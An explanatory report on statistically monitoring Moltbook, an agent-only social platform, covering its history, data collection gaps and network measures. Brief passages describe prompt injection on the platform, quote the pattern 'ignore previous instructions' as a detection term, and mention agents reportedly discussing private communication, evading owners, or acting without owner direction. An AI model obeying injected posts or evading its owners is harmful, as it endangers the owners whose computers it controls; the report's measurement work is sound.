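# Public monitoring of social platforms for AI agents: what regular statistics can show, and who may collect and publish them

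## What is an agent-only platform, and what would a public monitor of one report?

An agent-only platform is a social media site whose rules allow only AI agents to post. An AI agent is a program built on a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that uses software tools to take actions, such as sending an email, running a command on a computer or publishing a post. The best-known agent-only platform is Moltbook, a forum in the style of Reddit. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026, and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, bought it six weeks later. People are allowed to read Moltbook but not to post on it, though some have been posting since the first week.

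The posts are public, so outsiders can copy them. Researchers have copied millions and published counts of posts and agents, maps of who replies to whom, and estimates of how much of the content is harmful. Most of this work consists of single papers, each covering only the weeks in its dataset. A monitor is an outside system that regularly collects a platform's public data and publishes the results, much as a statistics office does with unemployment.

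### How an agent comes to post on Moltbook

An agent's owner is the person or organisation that sets it up. Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, a free assistant program that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. OpenClaw runs on the owner's machine, calls an outside language model such as Claude or DeepSeek, and receives the owner's instructions through a messaging app. Some of these agents are used for household tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* describes one that comments in Indonesian and reminds its owner's family to pray five times a day.

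An OpenClaw agent gets new abilities from "skills", bundles of written instructions that sometimes include scripts. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, went through Moltbook's skill two days after the launch. The owner sends the agent a link to a text file on Moltbook's server. Commands in that file save four files to the owner's machine and register an account through the site's API, the interface programs use to read from and write to the site. The agent then sends a claim link to its owner, who posts a tweet to prove ownership. Every account is a registered agent, and it becomes a verified agent once its owner completes the claim.

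After that, the owner doesn't need to do anything. OpenClaw has a timer called the heartbeat, and the skill adds a task for the agent to do when the timer fires. The task is to download the site's heartbeat file again and follow it if at least four hours have passed since the last visit to Moltbook. (Schlicht has put the usual gap at about 30 minutes, and owners can set their own.) The agent fetches these instruction files and reads the feed. The language model then produces a post, a comment, a vote or nothing, and any output goes to the site through the API. Posts appear in topic forums called submolts, Moltbook's version of subreddits.

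Under this arrangement, several people can influence what an agent posts. An owner can skip the timer and order a post immediately, or dictate the text. Whoever controls Moltbook's server can rewrite the files that every visiting agent downloads, which Willison was already worrying about in January. Attribution means deciding whether a post came from the agent running on its own, from its owner's prompt or from the platform's instructions. A reader can't tell from the post alone, because all three kinds look identical.

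### Moltbook's first ten months

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours of the launch, and that the site was receiving nearly 43,000 posts a day by 31 January. Agents debated their own consciousness, founded a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism and drafted manifestos on humanity's obsolescence. A cryptocurrency token named after the site rose more than 1,800% in a day.

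On 31 January 404 Media reported that an open database let anyone take control of any agent on Moltbook. The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly had found the flaw, and the security firm Wiz found it independently. Schlicht has said that he had an AI write all of Moltbook's code. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the code loaded by every visitor's browser contained a key to the site's database. This is normal if the database also has rules limiting which rows a key-holder can see, but Moltbook's had none. The key therefore gave access to everything in the database, including 1.5 million API tokens, each of which could be used to take over an account, some 35,000 email addresses, and 4,060 private conversations between agents, a few of which contained passwords for other companies' services. Wiz first contacted Schlicht at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and the last hole was closed at 01:00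 the next morning.

The most serious problem for anyone measuring activity on Moltbook is that outsiders could also write to the database, as Wiz proved by editing a live post. Nobody can now show that the posts, votes and scores from those first days are what the agents originally sent, and every dataset that starts in January contains those records.

The site went offline for about 44 hours and came back on 3 February. (Li gives both 31 January and 1 February as the start date, but the length of the outage fits 1 February better.) The restart cancelled every agent's API key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Researchers later used this accident as a natural experiment. In the same month Moltbook added a "reverse CAPTCHA", a lobster-themed maths puzzle in garbled text that an agent must solve within a short time limit before it can post. A language model reads the garbled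 text much faster than a person does. However, a person can get around the check by running a script that passes the puzzle to a language model, so a solved puzzle shows little more than that a model was involved somewhere.

Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March for an undisclosed sum and moved its team into Meta Superintelligence Labs. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) found no break in daily posting volume around that date.

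The site was still running at the end of November 2026, but very few new agents were joining by the summer. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) merged three collections and found 181,585 agents that had posted or commented by 15 June. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) covered activity up to 31 July and found 183,565. That is about 2,000 more agents in six and a half weeks, whereas Gautam and colleagues had recorded more than that on an average day in the site's first eleven weeks. The difference between the summer totals is rough because they come from different collections, but it would have to be wrong by a huge factor to hide a sharp slowdown. The October revision of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia, 2026, with Giordano De Marzo and Andres Marin) has the most recent figures: over 4 million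 posts, 19 million comments and approximately 185,000 active agents.

Platforms similar to Moltbook have been studied much less. Latent Space's *[AINews] Moltbook* (2026) compares Moltbook to SubredditSimulator, an older Reddit forum where bots wrote the posts. In February 2026 reporters found MoltMatch, an experimental dating site where agents make profiles for their owners, in at least one case without the owner's explicit direction. A site called The Collectives launched in October as a "better Moltbook", according to ClawBeat's *dont Show HN:made a better Moltbook(Meta) alt. for agents* (2026), a machine-written summary. On another site, pcell.si, agents review one another's claims and sign contracts. A Taiwanese news article, 張's *AI代理2026社交網絡* (2026), reports 135 active agents there, but it dates Moltbook's launch five months too late, so the figure deserves some caution.

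### How many agents are there?

Moltbook's size depends heavily on whether one counts agents or their owners. When Wiz examined the database, the site was advertising 1.5 million registered agents, but the table of owners listed about 17,000 people, an average of 88 agents each. That average is misleading because Moltbook didn't limit how fast anyone could register accounts, and a few people registered very large numbers of them. Neowin reported that one researcher's agent had registered 500,000 accounts, a third of the advertised total. Without those accounts, the average drops below 60, and the typical owner may well have had only one agent.

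Fortune (2026) reported more than 1.6 million registered agents on 5 February. By the end of April, the site's counter showed close to 2.9 million, and the site also displayed a separate count of verified agents.

| Date in 2026 | Registered | Verified | Had ever posted or commented | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | 32,912 | | | site counter, in Willison |
| 31 January | 1.5 million | | | Wiz |
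| 5 February | over 1.6 million | | | site counter, in Fortune |
| 14 April | | | 175,886 (posts only) | Gautam and colleagues |
| 29 April | 2,888,068 | 204,940 | | site counter |
| 6 June | 2,895,874 | 206,839 | | site counter |
| 15 June | | | 181,585 | Lai and colleagues |
| 31 July | | | 183,565 | Di Ciocco and colleagues |

In June, then, there were 14 registered agents for every verified one. Lai and colleagues found that 97% of the agents in their data carried the X handle of the human who had claimed them. So nearly everything on Moltbook comes from verified agents, while some 2.7 million registered accounts have no activity that an outsider can see.

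Even the count of agents that had ever posted overstates activity, since Gautam and colleagues found that 28.5% of posting agents had posted exactly once. When Lai and colleagues kept only agents that ran on a regular schedule and had written at least ten items, 30,076 remained. Depending on which agents one counts, one could honestly report Moltbook's population in June as 2.9 million, 207,000, 182,000 or 30,000, and newspapers will probably report the largest figure.

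None of these is a count of people. A verified agent has an owner, but one owner may have several agents, and the 17,000 figure became known only through a security hole that no longer exists. A monitor could legally get fairly close by counting the distinct X accounts used to claim agents every month. Anybody could do this, because each agent's public profile shows the handle of the claiming account, and the archive of Gautam and colleagues has a column for it. One person can hold several X accounts, but the count would still be far more informative than the number on the home page.

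### Why anyone would want regular figures

In Moltbook's first week, Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity", and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy marvelled at agents that seemed to be discussing how to talk in private. Others dismissed it within days. Fortune (2026) quoted Wiz's Gal Nagli calling the network "largely humans operating fleets of bots", and Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most viral screenshots either came from marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

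The dismissal had better evidence behind it, but a ratio of accounts to owners doesn't show what the remaining agents were doing, and debunking a screenshot doesn't show what was in the posts nobody captured. If agents really were swapping tips on evading their owners, neither side could say whether they did so in one post in ten or one in a million, or whether the share was rising. A regular report, meaning statistics on a platform published at fixed intervals with the same definitions each time, could answer those questions.

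### What the report would contain

The closest existing model for a public monitor is the Moltbook Observatory, which Gautam and colleagues run from the Simula research institutes in Oslo. The program checks Moltbook's API for new posts every two minutes, refreshes agent profiles every fifteen, and saves a snapshot of site-wide totals every hour. It never posts or votes. The team maintains a public dashboard and releases the stored data in instalments. Their paper on the first 78 days shows what the main entries in a regular report might look like.

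A public monitor should first report the volume of posts. In March and April, the median was 20,421 posts per day. The monitor should also report how many accounts were active in a stated period, such as the past day or month, because a running total of accounts since launch doesn't fall when agents leave.

Volume means little without a measure of concentration, that is, how much of the activity comes from how few accounts. The median agent in the archive wrote 4 posts and the busiest wrote 14,165. A single submolt, "general", held 60.4% of all posts. Li found that four accounts at one stage wrote 32% of all comments on the site, posting them less than a second apart, and that their share fell to 0.5% after Moltbook stepped in. A chart of comment volume alone would have made the activity of these four accounts look like a site-wide boom and then a slump in agent conversation.

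Network measures describe who talks to whom. The analyst draws an arrow from agent A to agent B whenever A comments on one of B's posts. For the archive, this gives a graph of 18,881 agents and 127,238 arrows. The analyst can then calculate reciprocity, which is roughly how often an agent that receives a comment from another comments back, and check whether the agents fall into separate clusters.

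Finally, a monitor would report the rates of risky content. Security researchers worry most about prompt injection, which is text written to make an AI agent that reads it follow the writer's instructions. On a site where every reader is an agent with access to somebody's computer, such a post can do damage just by being read. Gautam and colleagues searched for 11 typical patterns, such as "ignore previous instructions", and flagged 9,247 posts, or 0.35%.

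Moltbook's own counter can't replace a public monitor. It belongs to the company whose site it measures, and it shows running totals, which stay high after growth stops. Between 29 April and 6 June, the registered total rose by less than 0.3%, but the counter would still have shown 2.9 million agents. It also includes material that readers can't find. According to Lai and colleagues, the counter stood at 3,297,702 posts on 7 June, including deleted items and spam. Di Ciocco and colleagues collected posts from the site up to 31 July, almost eight weeks later, and found fewer than that.

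A single study has the opposite problem. Its definitions are usually published, but the next study uses different ones. Simula researchers reported prompt injection in 2.6% of the content they examined at the very start, according to Li, and a later Simula paper reported 0.35% over eleven weeks. Perhaps the attackers lost interest, or perhaps millions of posts about crypto tokens diluted an early burst. The two counts may also have used different search patterns on different material. Publishing monthly results from one fixed set of patterns would have settled which explanation was right.

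## How is the data collected, and how much is missed?

Two teams using the same definitions can publish different figures for Moltbook because their copies of the site differ. Almost every copy comes from a program that requests posts or comments from the API one batch at a time. Coverage, the share of what was posted that the monitor captured, depends on how often the program sends requests and what it requests. The best collections contain nearly all posts, but coverage of comments varies enormously between collections.

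### From the API to the archive

The Moltbook Observatory is a good example because Gautam and colleagues have published the code for collecting and exporting its data. Every two minutes, the collector fetches the 50 newest posts. It stores everything it fetches in a SQLite database (a database kept in a single file), with a table for each kind of record.

For each public release, an export script selects everything the collector has fetched since the script last ran and writes one file for each day of activity. Scores and comment counts keep changing after a post appears, so the script also re-exports the previous seven days of posts, comments and profiles. If the same post appears twice, the script matches the copies by ID and keeps the newer one. Repeated text remains after these duplicate records are removed, and 374,844 posts (14.3% of the release) have the same author and title as another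 post.

Seven days is long enough for most votes and comments to arrive. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia followed 757,146 posts for at least three days and found that after 24 hours the average post had 99.4% of its three-day upvotes and 98.3% of its three-day comments. However, the re-export includes only changes that the collector picked up. On a typical day the 50 newest posts span about three and a half minutes, so a post soon drops out of the regular poll, and the export doesn't count how many records changed later. The archive also keeps only the newest copy of each post, so it shows the latest score but not whether the votes arrived over a day or in one suspicious burst.

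The release described in the paper covers 78 days, from 27 January to 14 April 2026. It contains 2,615,098 posts by 175,886 agents, and 1,213,007 comments. The published figures are easy to check because the files take up 1.45 GiB and the team's full analysis runs on a laptop in about 90 minutes.

### Does the collector keep up with the posts?

A collector that takes 50 posts every two minutes can store at most 36,000 posts a day, well above the March and April median of 20,421. Gautam and colleagues conclude that coverage in those months was nearly complete.

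That conclusion is a bit circular, since the median comes from the archive itself and would also be lower if the collector missed posts. A daily figure can also hide bursts. If agents publish 80 posts in two minutes, the regular poll misses 30 of them, even on a quiet day.

Moltbook's own post counter provides an independent check on the archive. Ayan (2026), *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, recorded a count of 2,364,747 on 29 March, and Lai and colleagues recorded 3,297,702 on 7 June. A straight line between the two readings gives about 2.58 million posts on 14 April, while adding 20,421 a day to the March reading gives 2.69 million. The archive has 2.62 million, so it can't be missing much.

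The paper seems to contradict this. It reports 371,085 posts for 9 February, the busiest day in the site's history, and estimates that the collector sampled fewer than 10% of them. It is unclear whether 371,085 is the number of posts on the platform or in the archive. If it were the platform's number, the archive would be missing more than 330,000 posts from that day alone, and its total could not be so close to the counter's.

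Other datasets give nearly the same total. Ayan ran a separate crawl and stored 371,221 posts for 9 February, 136 more than 371,085. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) merged ten public datasets and counted 356,389 cryptocurrency posts that day, which it gives as 96.0% of the total, so the total was about 371,000. The figure of 371,085 is therefore almost certainly the archive's own count, and it is close to complete.

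The "fewer than 10%" probably comes from the polling schedule, since 36,000 is 9.7% of 371,085. If so, it is the share of posts the collector could capture live, with the rest added later. MoltNet gives some support for this. Its ten sources, which included the Observatory's archive as of the end of February, together held 1.04 million posts. If March and April ran near the median rate, the April release has around 1.7 million posts from before March. Several hundred thousand old posts must then have entered the archive after February, though the paper says only that historical coverage "accumulates over time".

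Leaving 9 February out of a dataset makes Moltbook look smaller and much more conversational than it was. Nearly all the posts that day followed MBC-20, a convention under which an agent claims units of a crypto token by posting a short line of machine-readable text. Ayan found that 73,750 agents made their first post that day, 43% of all the agents that had posted by the end of March.

### Why are most of the comments missing?

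The API reports a comment count for every post. In the archive, 728,759 posts have a count above zero, but only 173,157 of them (23.8%) have any comments stored. Moltbook's counter showed 14,283,289 comments on 29 March. Two weeks later, the archive had 1.2 million, less than a tenth of that number.

Gautam and colleagues give two reasons why the collector missed some comments. It only started fetching them on 2 February, and the API limits how many requests a program can make. Comments take more requests to collect than posts, because one request returns 50 posts, while comments need at least one request per post and several for long threads.

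I don't think the limit explains a gap this size.

According to Ayan, the API accepts about 100 requests a minute and returns up to about 100 comments for each. At that rate, one request for each of the 728,759 posts would take five days, and the collector had ten weeks. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes a crawl of Moltbook from the University of Passau that stored comments for 519,297 of the 530,244 posts that had any, or 98%. The Observatory's gap seems to result from how its designers allocated their requests, which they could change.

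Every measure built on the archive's comments is doubtful for now, because the archive is probably missing more than half of the agents that commented. It contains 19,356 commenters, while Di Ciocco and colleagues found 45,507 by the end of July. Their data runs three and a half months longer, but few new agents joined in that time.

Missed comments also lower measured reciprocity, the share of links between agents that are returned. If agents A and B comment on each other's posts, the pair counts as reciprocal only if the monitor catches both directions. If the monitor keeps each link with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a share *r* of links is really returned, the measured reciprocity is *r* × *p*. A monitor that keeps a quarter of the links would therefore report a quarter of the true reciprocity. Real losses aren't random, because links between agents that comment on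 each other repeatedly are more likely to be recorded, so dividing by *p* wouldn't correct the figure.

Changes in collection can also distort trends. If the team doubled its comment requests next month, a chart of stored comments would make agents appear to comment more, even if their activity hadn't changed. Gautam and colleagues advise researchers to study interaction using the stored comments rather than the comment count attached to each post. That makes sense for network analysis, which requires knowing who wrote each comment. But the attached count is better for measuring volume because it includes comments the collector never fetched.

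### How different do other copies of the site look?

Other teams used their requests differently. The Passau crawler ran for 40 days and returned to 7,243 busy threads to collect the deeper replies. De Marzo and colleagues' crawler continuously looks for new posts and then requests each one with its full tree of comments. For *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) went through three public feeds to the end and then fetched every post's page, without needing to log in.

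| Collection | Ends (2026) | Posts | Comments | Comments per post | Posts with a comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 28 February | 1,044,201 | 3,156,286 | 3.0 | 34% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 9 March | 1,312,238 | 6,706,016 | 5.1 | 40% |
| Ayan | 29 March | 2,194,643 | 11,248,895 | 5.1 | 28% |
| Gautam and colleagues | 14 April | 2,615,098 | 1,213,007 | 0.5 | 7% stored, 28% by the site's count |
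| De Marzo and colleagues | 6 October | 4,189,979 | 19,617,496 | 4.7 | 44% |

Moltbook's own counts, which are in the Observatory's archive, agree with Ayan's crawl. But someone who had only the comments stored in that archive would think that agents on the site almost never reply to anything.

The Passau data from Zerhoudi and colleagues has the opposite weakness. It covers comments well but is missing many posts. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (Hua, Lin and Hsieh, 2026) uses a snapshot that ends one week later and has 2,126,738 posts, over 800,000 more. An ordinary week in March would account for perhaps 200,000 of those, so the Passau crawl seems to have missed around 600,000 posts, close to a third of the site at that point. Most of the missing posts must have had no comments, because the Passau data has 86% as many commented posts as Ayan but only 60% as many posts overall. Their absence raises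 the share of posts with a comment in the Passau data.

Missed posts may also have shifted the apparent peak. Zerhoudi and colleagues put the busiest period for posts at 11–12 February, with 148,897 posts a day, and attribute the surge to a change in Moltbook's instruction files. Three other datasets show the peak on 9 February, at about 371,000 posts. Perhaps the Passau crawler fell behind during the flood of token posts. If the surge really came two days earlier, the instruction-file explanation needs to be re-examined.

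Merging datasets is of limited help. Nine of MoltNet's ten sources stop by 11 February, so the last 17 days of its nominal month depend on the Observatory alone, when the archive still had large gaps. MoltNet does keep a dated history of scores and karma (an agent's running total of approval), unlike the Observatory's export.

Comment totals also vary because a small share of posts holds most of the comments. In the data of De Marzo and colleagues, 0.49% of posts have 100 comments or more, and those posts account for roughly 62% of all comments. Spam bots had flooded 33,578 posts with about 10 million comments, half of everything the crawler stored. The number of comments per post therefore depends heavily on how much spam a crawler collects. The busiest day in Ayan's data has 4.4 million comments, and the busiest day in the Passau team's data has 2.2 million. The share of posts with at least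 one comment is more reliable, because a flooded post counts only once.

The timing of a crawl also affects how much is missed. When Hua and colleagues went back to the live site to rebuild threads, some comments in their earlier snapshot had disappeared. They kept those comments and flagged them. A team that first crawled the site then would not have known the comments had existed, so a monitor that wants to report on deleted material has to collect it as it is posted.

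### Which figures can only Moltbook supply?

Some of the archive's fields are numbers that Moltbook's server calculates and nobody outside can reproduce. The hourly snapshots include an average sentiment score for the site, but Moltbook doesn't disclose how it calculates the score. They also include a list of top words, but there is no documentation of how many words it holds or how recent the posts are. The Observatory's team therefore counts words itself and calculates its own sentiment score by averaging the scores from two standard programs, VADER and TextBlob. Anyone can rerun that calculation, but the result may still be wrong because both programs were built for human writing and could easily score crypto words such as "moon" and "explode" incorrectly.

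The karma data are worse. In MoltNet, which ends in February, one account has 14,626,611 karma, more than all 13.5 million votes on posts that De Marzo and colleagues counted over more than eight months. In the Passau data, the highest value is about 235,000, held by an agent with four posts. Outsiders could write to the open database in the first week, which might explain some of this. Whatever the cause, a monitor shouldn't present karma as a measure of what other agents think of an account.

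Timestamps also come from the server. *Autoreflection* (2026) can look for bursts of three or more items within two seconds because Moltbook's timestamps are precise to fractions of a second. A collector that polls every two minutes can confirm only roughly when a new post appeared, so it can't confirm a two-second burst.

### Can outsiders still collect the data?

The Observatory's archive kept growing after the April release. In their May paper, Brach and colleagues list 2.73 million posts and 1.34 million comments, which is about one more week of posts than the April release contained. It is unclear how regularly the team has exported new data since then, so anyone using the archive for recent months should first check the date of its newest file.

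The API stayed open after Meta's purchase. Di Ciocco and colleagues used it to collect posts up to 31 July, and De Marzo and colleagues were still using it on 6 October, almost seven months after the sale. The one clear restriction came much earlier, when the limit of 1,000 comments per request in the site's first days dropped to 100. Access to long threads may have improved. Zerhoudi and colleagues wrote in April that the API offered no way to page through deep threads, but De Marzo and colleagues' crawler does page through them, and the largest thread it has stored has 113,707 comments.

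For recent months, the dataset of De Marzo and colleagues is a safer choice because it is public, reaches at least to October, and the team updates it continuously. But it also has a gap, since from June onwards the crawler caught only about 85% of new posts as they appeared. Volume can't be the reason, because by October the site was down to about 10,000 posts a day, less than a third of what even the Observatory's schedule could handle.

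## What do network statistics say about these platforms?

Agents on Moltbook distribute their attention much as people do on Reddit, but they seldom reply to each other. The second finding is less certain than most papers suggest. Published figures for reciprocity range from about 1% to almost 20%, and differing definitions, missing comments and spam bots could explain most of the variation.

### The measures, worked out for five agents

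Suppose agent A writes a post. B, C, D and E each comment on it, and A replies to B's comment. The analyst draws an arrow from each commenter to the author of the post or comment it answered. That gives *n* = 5 agents and *L* = 5 arrows, four pointing at A and one from A to B.

Density is the share of all possible arrows that exist, *L* / (*n*(*n* − 1)), which here is 5/20 or 0.25. Arrows per agent would be a better figure to publish, because the number of possible arrows grows with the square of the number of agents, so density tends to fall as a site grows. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) reports a density of 0.0020 among 5,981 agents in the first three and a half days. The archive of Gautam and colleagues gives 0.00036 among 18,881 agents. Density is more than 80% lower in the archive, but arrows per agent fell only from 11.7 to 6.7, and comments missing from the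 archive account for part of that drop.

Reciprocity is the share of arrows that have a matching arrow in the opposite direction. It equals 2*M* / *L*, where *M* is the number of pairs with arrows both ways. A and B are the only such pair, so reciprocity is 2/5, or 40%. A rise might mean that agents had started holding conversations, or that one owner's agents were commenting on each other to look popular.

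Thread depth is the number of steps from a comment back to the post. The four comments on A's post have depth 1 and A's reply has depth 2, so the mean depth is 1.2 and the maximum is 2. A deeper thread normally indicates a longer exchange, but two bots stuck replying to each other would also produce a deep thread.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 (every agent has the same amount) to nearly 1 (one agent has everything). It is the sum of the gaps between all pairs of agents, counting each pair in both directions, divided by 2*n*²*m*, where *n* is the number of agents and *m* is the average. For comments received, A has 4, B has 1 and the other three have none. The gaps add up to 36 and the average is 1, so the Gini is 36/50 = 0.72. For comments written it is 0, because each agent wrote one. If the Gini for comments written jumped, a few accounts would probably be flooding the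 site. If it jumped for upvotes while posting stayed the same, the likely causes would be vote manipulation or a change in how the feed ranks posts.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are far more common than a bell curve would allow. If the five agents wrote 1, 1, 2, 4 and 92 posts, the median would be 2, but the mean would be 20, which isn't close to any agent's count. In the most common model, the power law, the probability of a value *x* is proportional to *x* to the power −α. A smaller α means a heavier tail, so a fall in α over time would mean that the biggest accounts or threads were pulling further away from the rest. When α is below 2, the average doesn't settle as the sample grows, because each larger sample brings in an account big enough to shift it. Holtz estimates that α is 1.70 for posts and comments per agent, so a regular report should give medians.

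### Where do agents resemble people?

The best evidence for a resemblance to human platforms comes from De Marzo and colleagues, who applied methods from older Reddit and Twitter studies to eight months of data, excluding threads flooded by spam bots. Comments per post are heavy-tailed, with α = 2.22 against 1.7 to 1.9 on Reddit, so giant threads exist but are somewhat rarer than on Reddit. The exponent is only a rough summary, because a lognormal curve fits the full period better than a power law. Posts per submolt are also heavy-tailed, with α = 1.54, but this result excludes the five default submolts, including the dominant "general".

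As attention fades, a thread's relative growth falls roughly in inverse proportion to its age. The curve looks much the same for posts from seven different months and is close to what Asur and colleagues found on Twitter in 2011. The number of direct replies to a post grows in step with the size of the discussion, as on Reddit.

Upvotes behave differently. On Reddit, a post with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook it has about six times as many, because upvotes grow as the number of comments to the power 0.79. De Marzo and colleagues tested four explanations:

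- Large threads might attract more downvotes. But downvotes are only 0.31% of all votes, and their share doesn't rise with thread size.
- Agents might be voting for well-known authors. Karma and followers do predict upvotes, but the exponent stays below 1 among authors of similar standing.
- Votes might stop arriving before comments do. Both are nearly complete after a day.
- Large threads might be arguments, which attract replies and few upvotes. The word lists the team used to detect disagreement gave no support for this.

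They call the cause an open question. Repeat commenting, which they don't list, is one possible cause. An agent can comment on the same post many times but is presumably meant to vote on it only once, so if large threads have more comments per agent, upvotes will lag behind comments. The team's spam filter removes threads with fewer than one distinct author per five comments, so it still lets through threads with almost five comments per agent. Fitting upvotes against the number of distinct commenters would test this.

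### How often do agents answer each other?

*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a reciprocity of 0.95% in the first twelve days. Holtz used the same formula and found 19.7% in the first three and a half days. Some researchers prefer to divide the number of mutual pairs by the number of connected pairs, *M* / (*L* − *M*), which gives 1/4, or 25%, for the five agents, so the table shows both versions.

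| Source | Period (2026) | Arrows | Mutual pairs | Share of arrows returned | Share of connected pairs | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 70,145 | 6,899 | 19.7% | 10.9% | 19.7% |
| Price and colleagues | 28 January – 8 February | 109,032 | 520 | 0.95% | 0.48% | 0.95% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January – 9 March | 1,151,825 | 18,855 | 3.3% | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| Gautam and colleagues | 27 January – 14 April | 127,238 | 1,774 | 2.8% | 1.4% | 5.85% |

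Missing comments probably explain most of the gap between Holtz's reciprocity figure and that of Price and colleagues. For 30 January, Holtz has about 57,600 comments, while Price and colleagues have 3,040, or 5% as many. If the losses were random, measured reciprocity would shrink in proportion, from 19.7% to about 1%. The match is partly luck, since the periods differ and comments aren't the same as arrows, but the size of the effect is right.

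Price and colleagues' rule for drawing arrows lowers reciprocity further. They collected only comments made directly on posts, and every arrow points to the post's author. This leaves out A's reply to B, so reciprocity among the five agents drops from 40% to zero, even though A and B had a conversation.

Zerhoudi and colleagues had good comment coverage and still found reciprocity of only 3.3%. Reciprocity may really have fallen after the first days. Spam bots would also lower it, because an account that comments on thousands of strangers adds thousands of arrows that nobody returns. In Price and colleagues' data, one account had commented on 3,473 others, which produced 3% of all the arrows. A monitor should publish reciprocity with and without the busiest commenters.

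The 5.85% from Gautam and colleagues doesn't follow from their own counts. With 1,774 mutual pairs and 127,238 arrows, either formula gives less than 3%, and the paper doesn't define the rate. A likely explanation is that their code counts agents that comment on their own posts. The team draws arrows to the post's author, so when A replies to B under A's own post, the graph records an arrow from A to itself. A simple check for an arrow in the opposite direction would count every such loop as mutual. Getting from 2.8% to 5.85% would take about 3,900 loops, one for each agent that had commented under its own post, which is plausible because 14.6% of the interactions in the archive are agents commenting on their own posts. The team may instead have weighted each arrow by its number of comments. The paper describes the analysis code as public, so rerunning it could settle the matter.

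Zerhoudi and colleagues compare their figure of about 3% with 22% to 60% on human platforms, but that range mixes different kinds of link. The 22% is the share of Twitter follower ties that were mutual in a 2010 study by Kwak and colleagues. Following someone back takes one click and lasts for years, whereas returning a comment requires thinking of something to say. The 30% to 60% comes from a study of Reddit communities, and it's unclear whether that study used the same rule to define directed links.

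Researchers can compare a network with randomly shuffled versions of itself instead of with a human network. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) does this with a snapshot from 2 February that contains 17,417 agents and 161,320 directed links. It shuffles the links but keeps the number that each agent sent and received. Groups of three agents with mutual links were rarer in the real network than in the shuffled ones, and a few hyperactive accounts can't fully explain this difference. The paper also reports that triangles of connected agents are more common than chance by one measure but less common by another. The second measure uses a random sample of 5,000 agents and should be repeated on the full network.

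### How deep do the threads go?

Holtz found a mean depth of 1.07 and that 93.5% of comments never received a reply. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 85.6% of threads are flat, meaning that every comment answers the post rather than another comment, but De Marzo and colleagues found that only 13.2% of discussions are flat.

These figures are compatible because De Marzo and colleagues looked only at discussions with at least 25 comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues included every thread with at least one comment, and a thread with only one comment is always flat. Their crawler also missed some nested replies, which made threads look shallower.

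Moltbook threads get wider as they grow, but hardly any deeper. Large discussions have a median maximum depth of 3 and rarely go beyond 7, while Holtz cites earlier work in which Reddit threads commonly reach 10 or more once a conversation develops.

Depth also shows how a matching curve can mislead. De Marzo and colleagues plotted depth against width, both adjusted for thread size, and found the same inverse relationship that earlier studies had found on Reddit and Twitter. On Moltbook, the curve arises because depth hardly changes with thread size. A report that published only the curve would make the conversations look more like human ones than they are.

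### How does Moltbook compare with the young Reddit?

In August 2026, Di Ciocco and colleagues made the fairest comparison so far between Moltbook and Reddit. They used Reddit data from 23 January to 26 July 2008, starting when users could first create their own subreddits, and defined directed links between users by the same rule on both sites. They then sorted every connected group of three users into 13 possible patterns. The pattern in which one user comments on two others, with no other links among the three, was much more common on Moltbook. Most of the other patterns, including those with mutual links, were more common on Reddit.

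This is the strongest evidence that agents reciprocate less than people do, but spam bots may exaggerate it. An account that comments on *k* others creates up to *k*(*k* − 1)/2 one-way groups. The account with 3,473 targets could produce six million by itself, and the paper doesn't mention removing spam accounts. It also doesn't give overall reciprocity for either site. The data from both sites is public, so anyone could calculate 2*M* / *L* for each, which would give a far better human baseline than the 22% to 60%.

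Agents and people also differ in how long they stay. On Moltbook, tens of thousands of accounts were active for less than two weeks and only hundreds for three months or more, while Reddit accounts were spread fairly evenly across all durations. Agents also comment in fewer communities than similarly active Reddit users.

Posts on Moltbook also match their community's topic less closely than posts on Reddit do. Di Ciocco and colleagues used a language model to turn post titles and community names into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, then measured the distance between them. On a scale where 0 is the closest match, the average distance between a community's name and its post titles was 0.55 on Moltbook and 0.46 on Reddit. Over the six months, post titles in submolts drifted further from the submolts' names.

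Agents post throughout the day rather than on a human schedule. In the archive of Gautam and colleagues, each hour of the day accounts for 3.5% to 5.3% of posts. Price and colleagues found more than half of posts in six hours of the day, but one burst could have produced that pattern, because they had only 20,040 posts and 7,899 of those came from 2 February.

### How concentrated is attention, and can the votes be trusted?

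A small minority of agents does most of the writing and receives most of the attention. Holtz found a Gini coefficient of 0.839 for posts and comments together. Hou and Ji found that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. Price and colleagues found Gini coefficients of 0.601 for posts, 0.926 for comments and 0.992 for upvotes received.

Each of these statistics depends on which accounts are counted. The posting figures that Price and colleagues list imply a Gini coefficient of about 0.4 among agents that had posted at least once, so their figure of 0.601 must include the 4,891 accounts that only commented. Adding Moltbook's 2.7 million silent accounts would push the coefficient above 0.9, even if the other agents had all posted equally.

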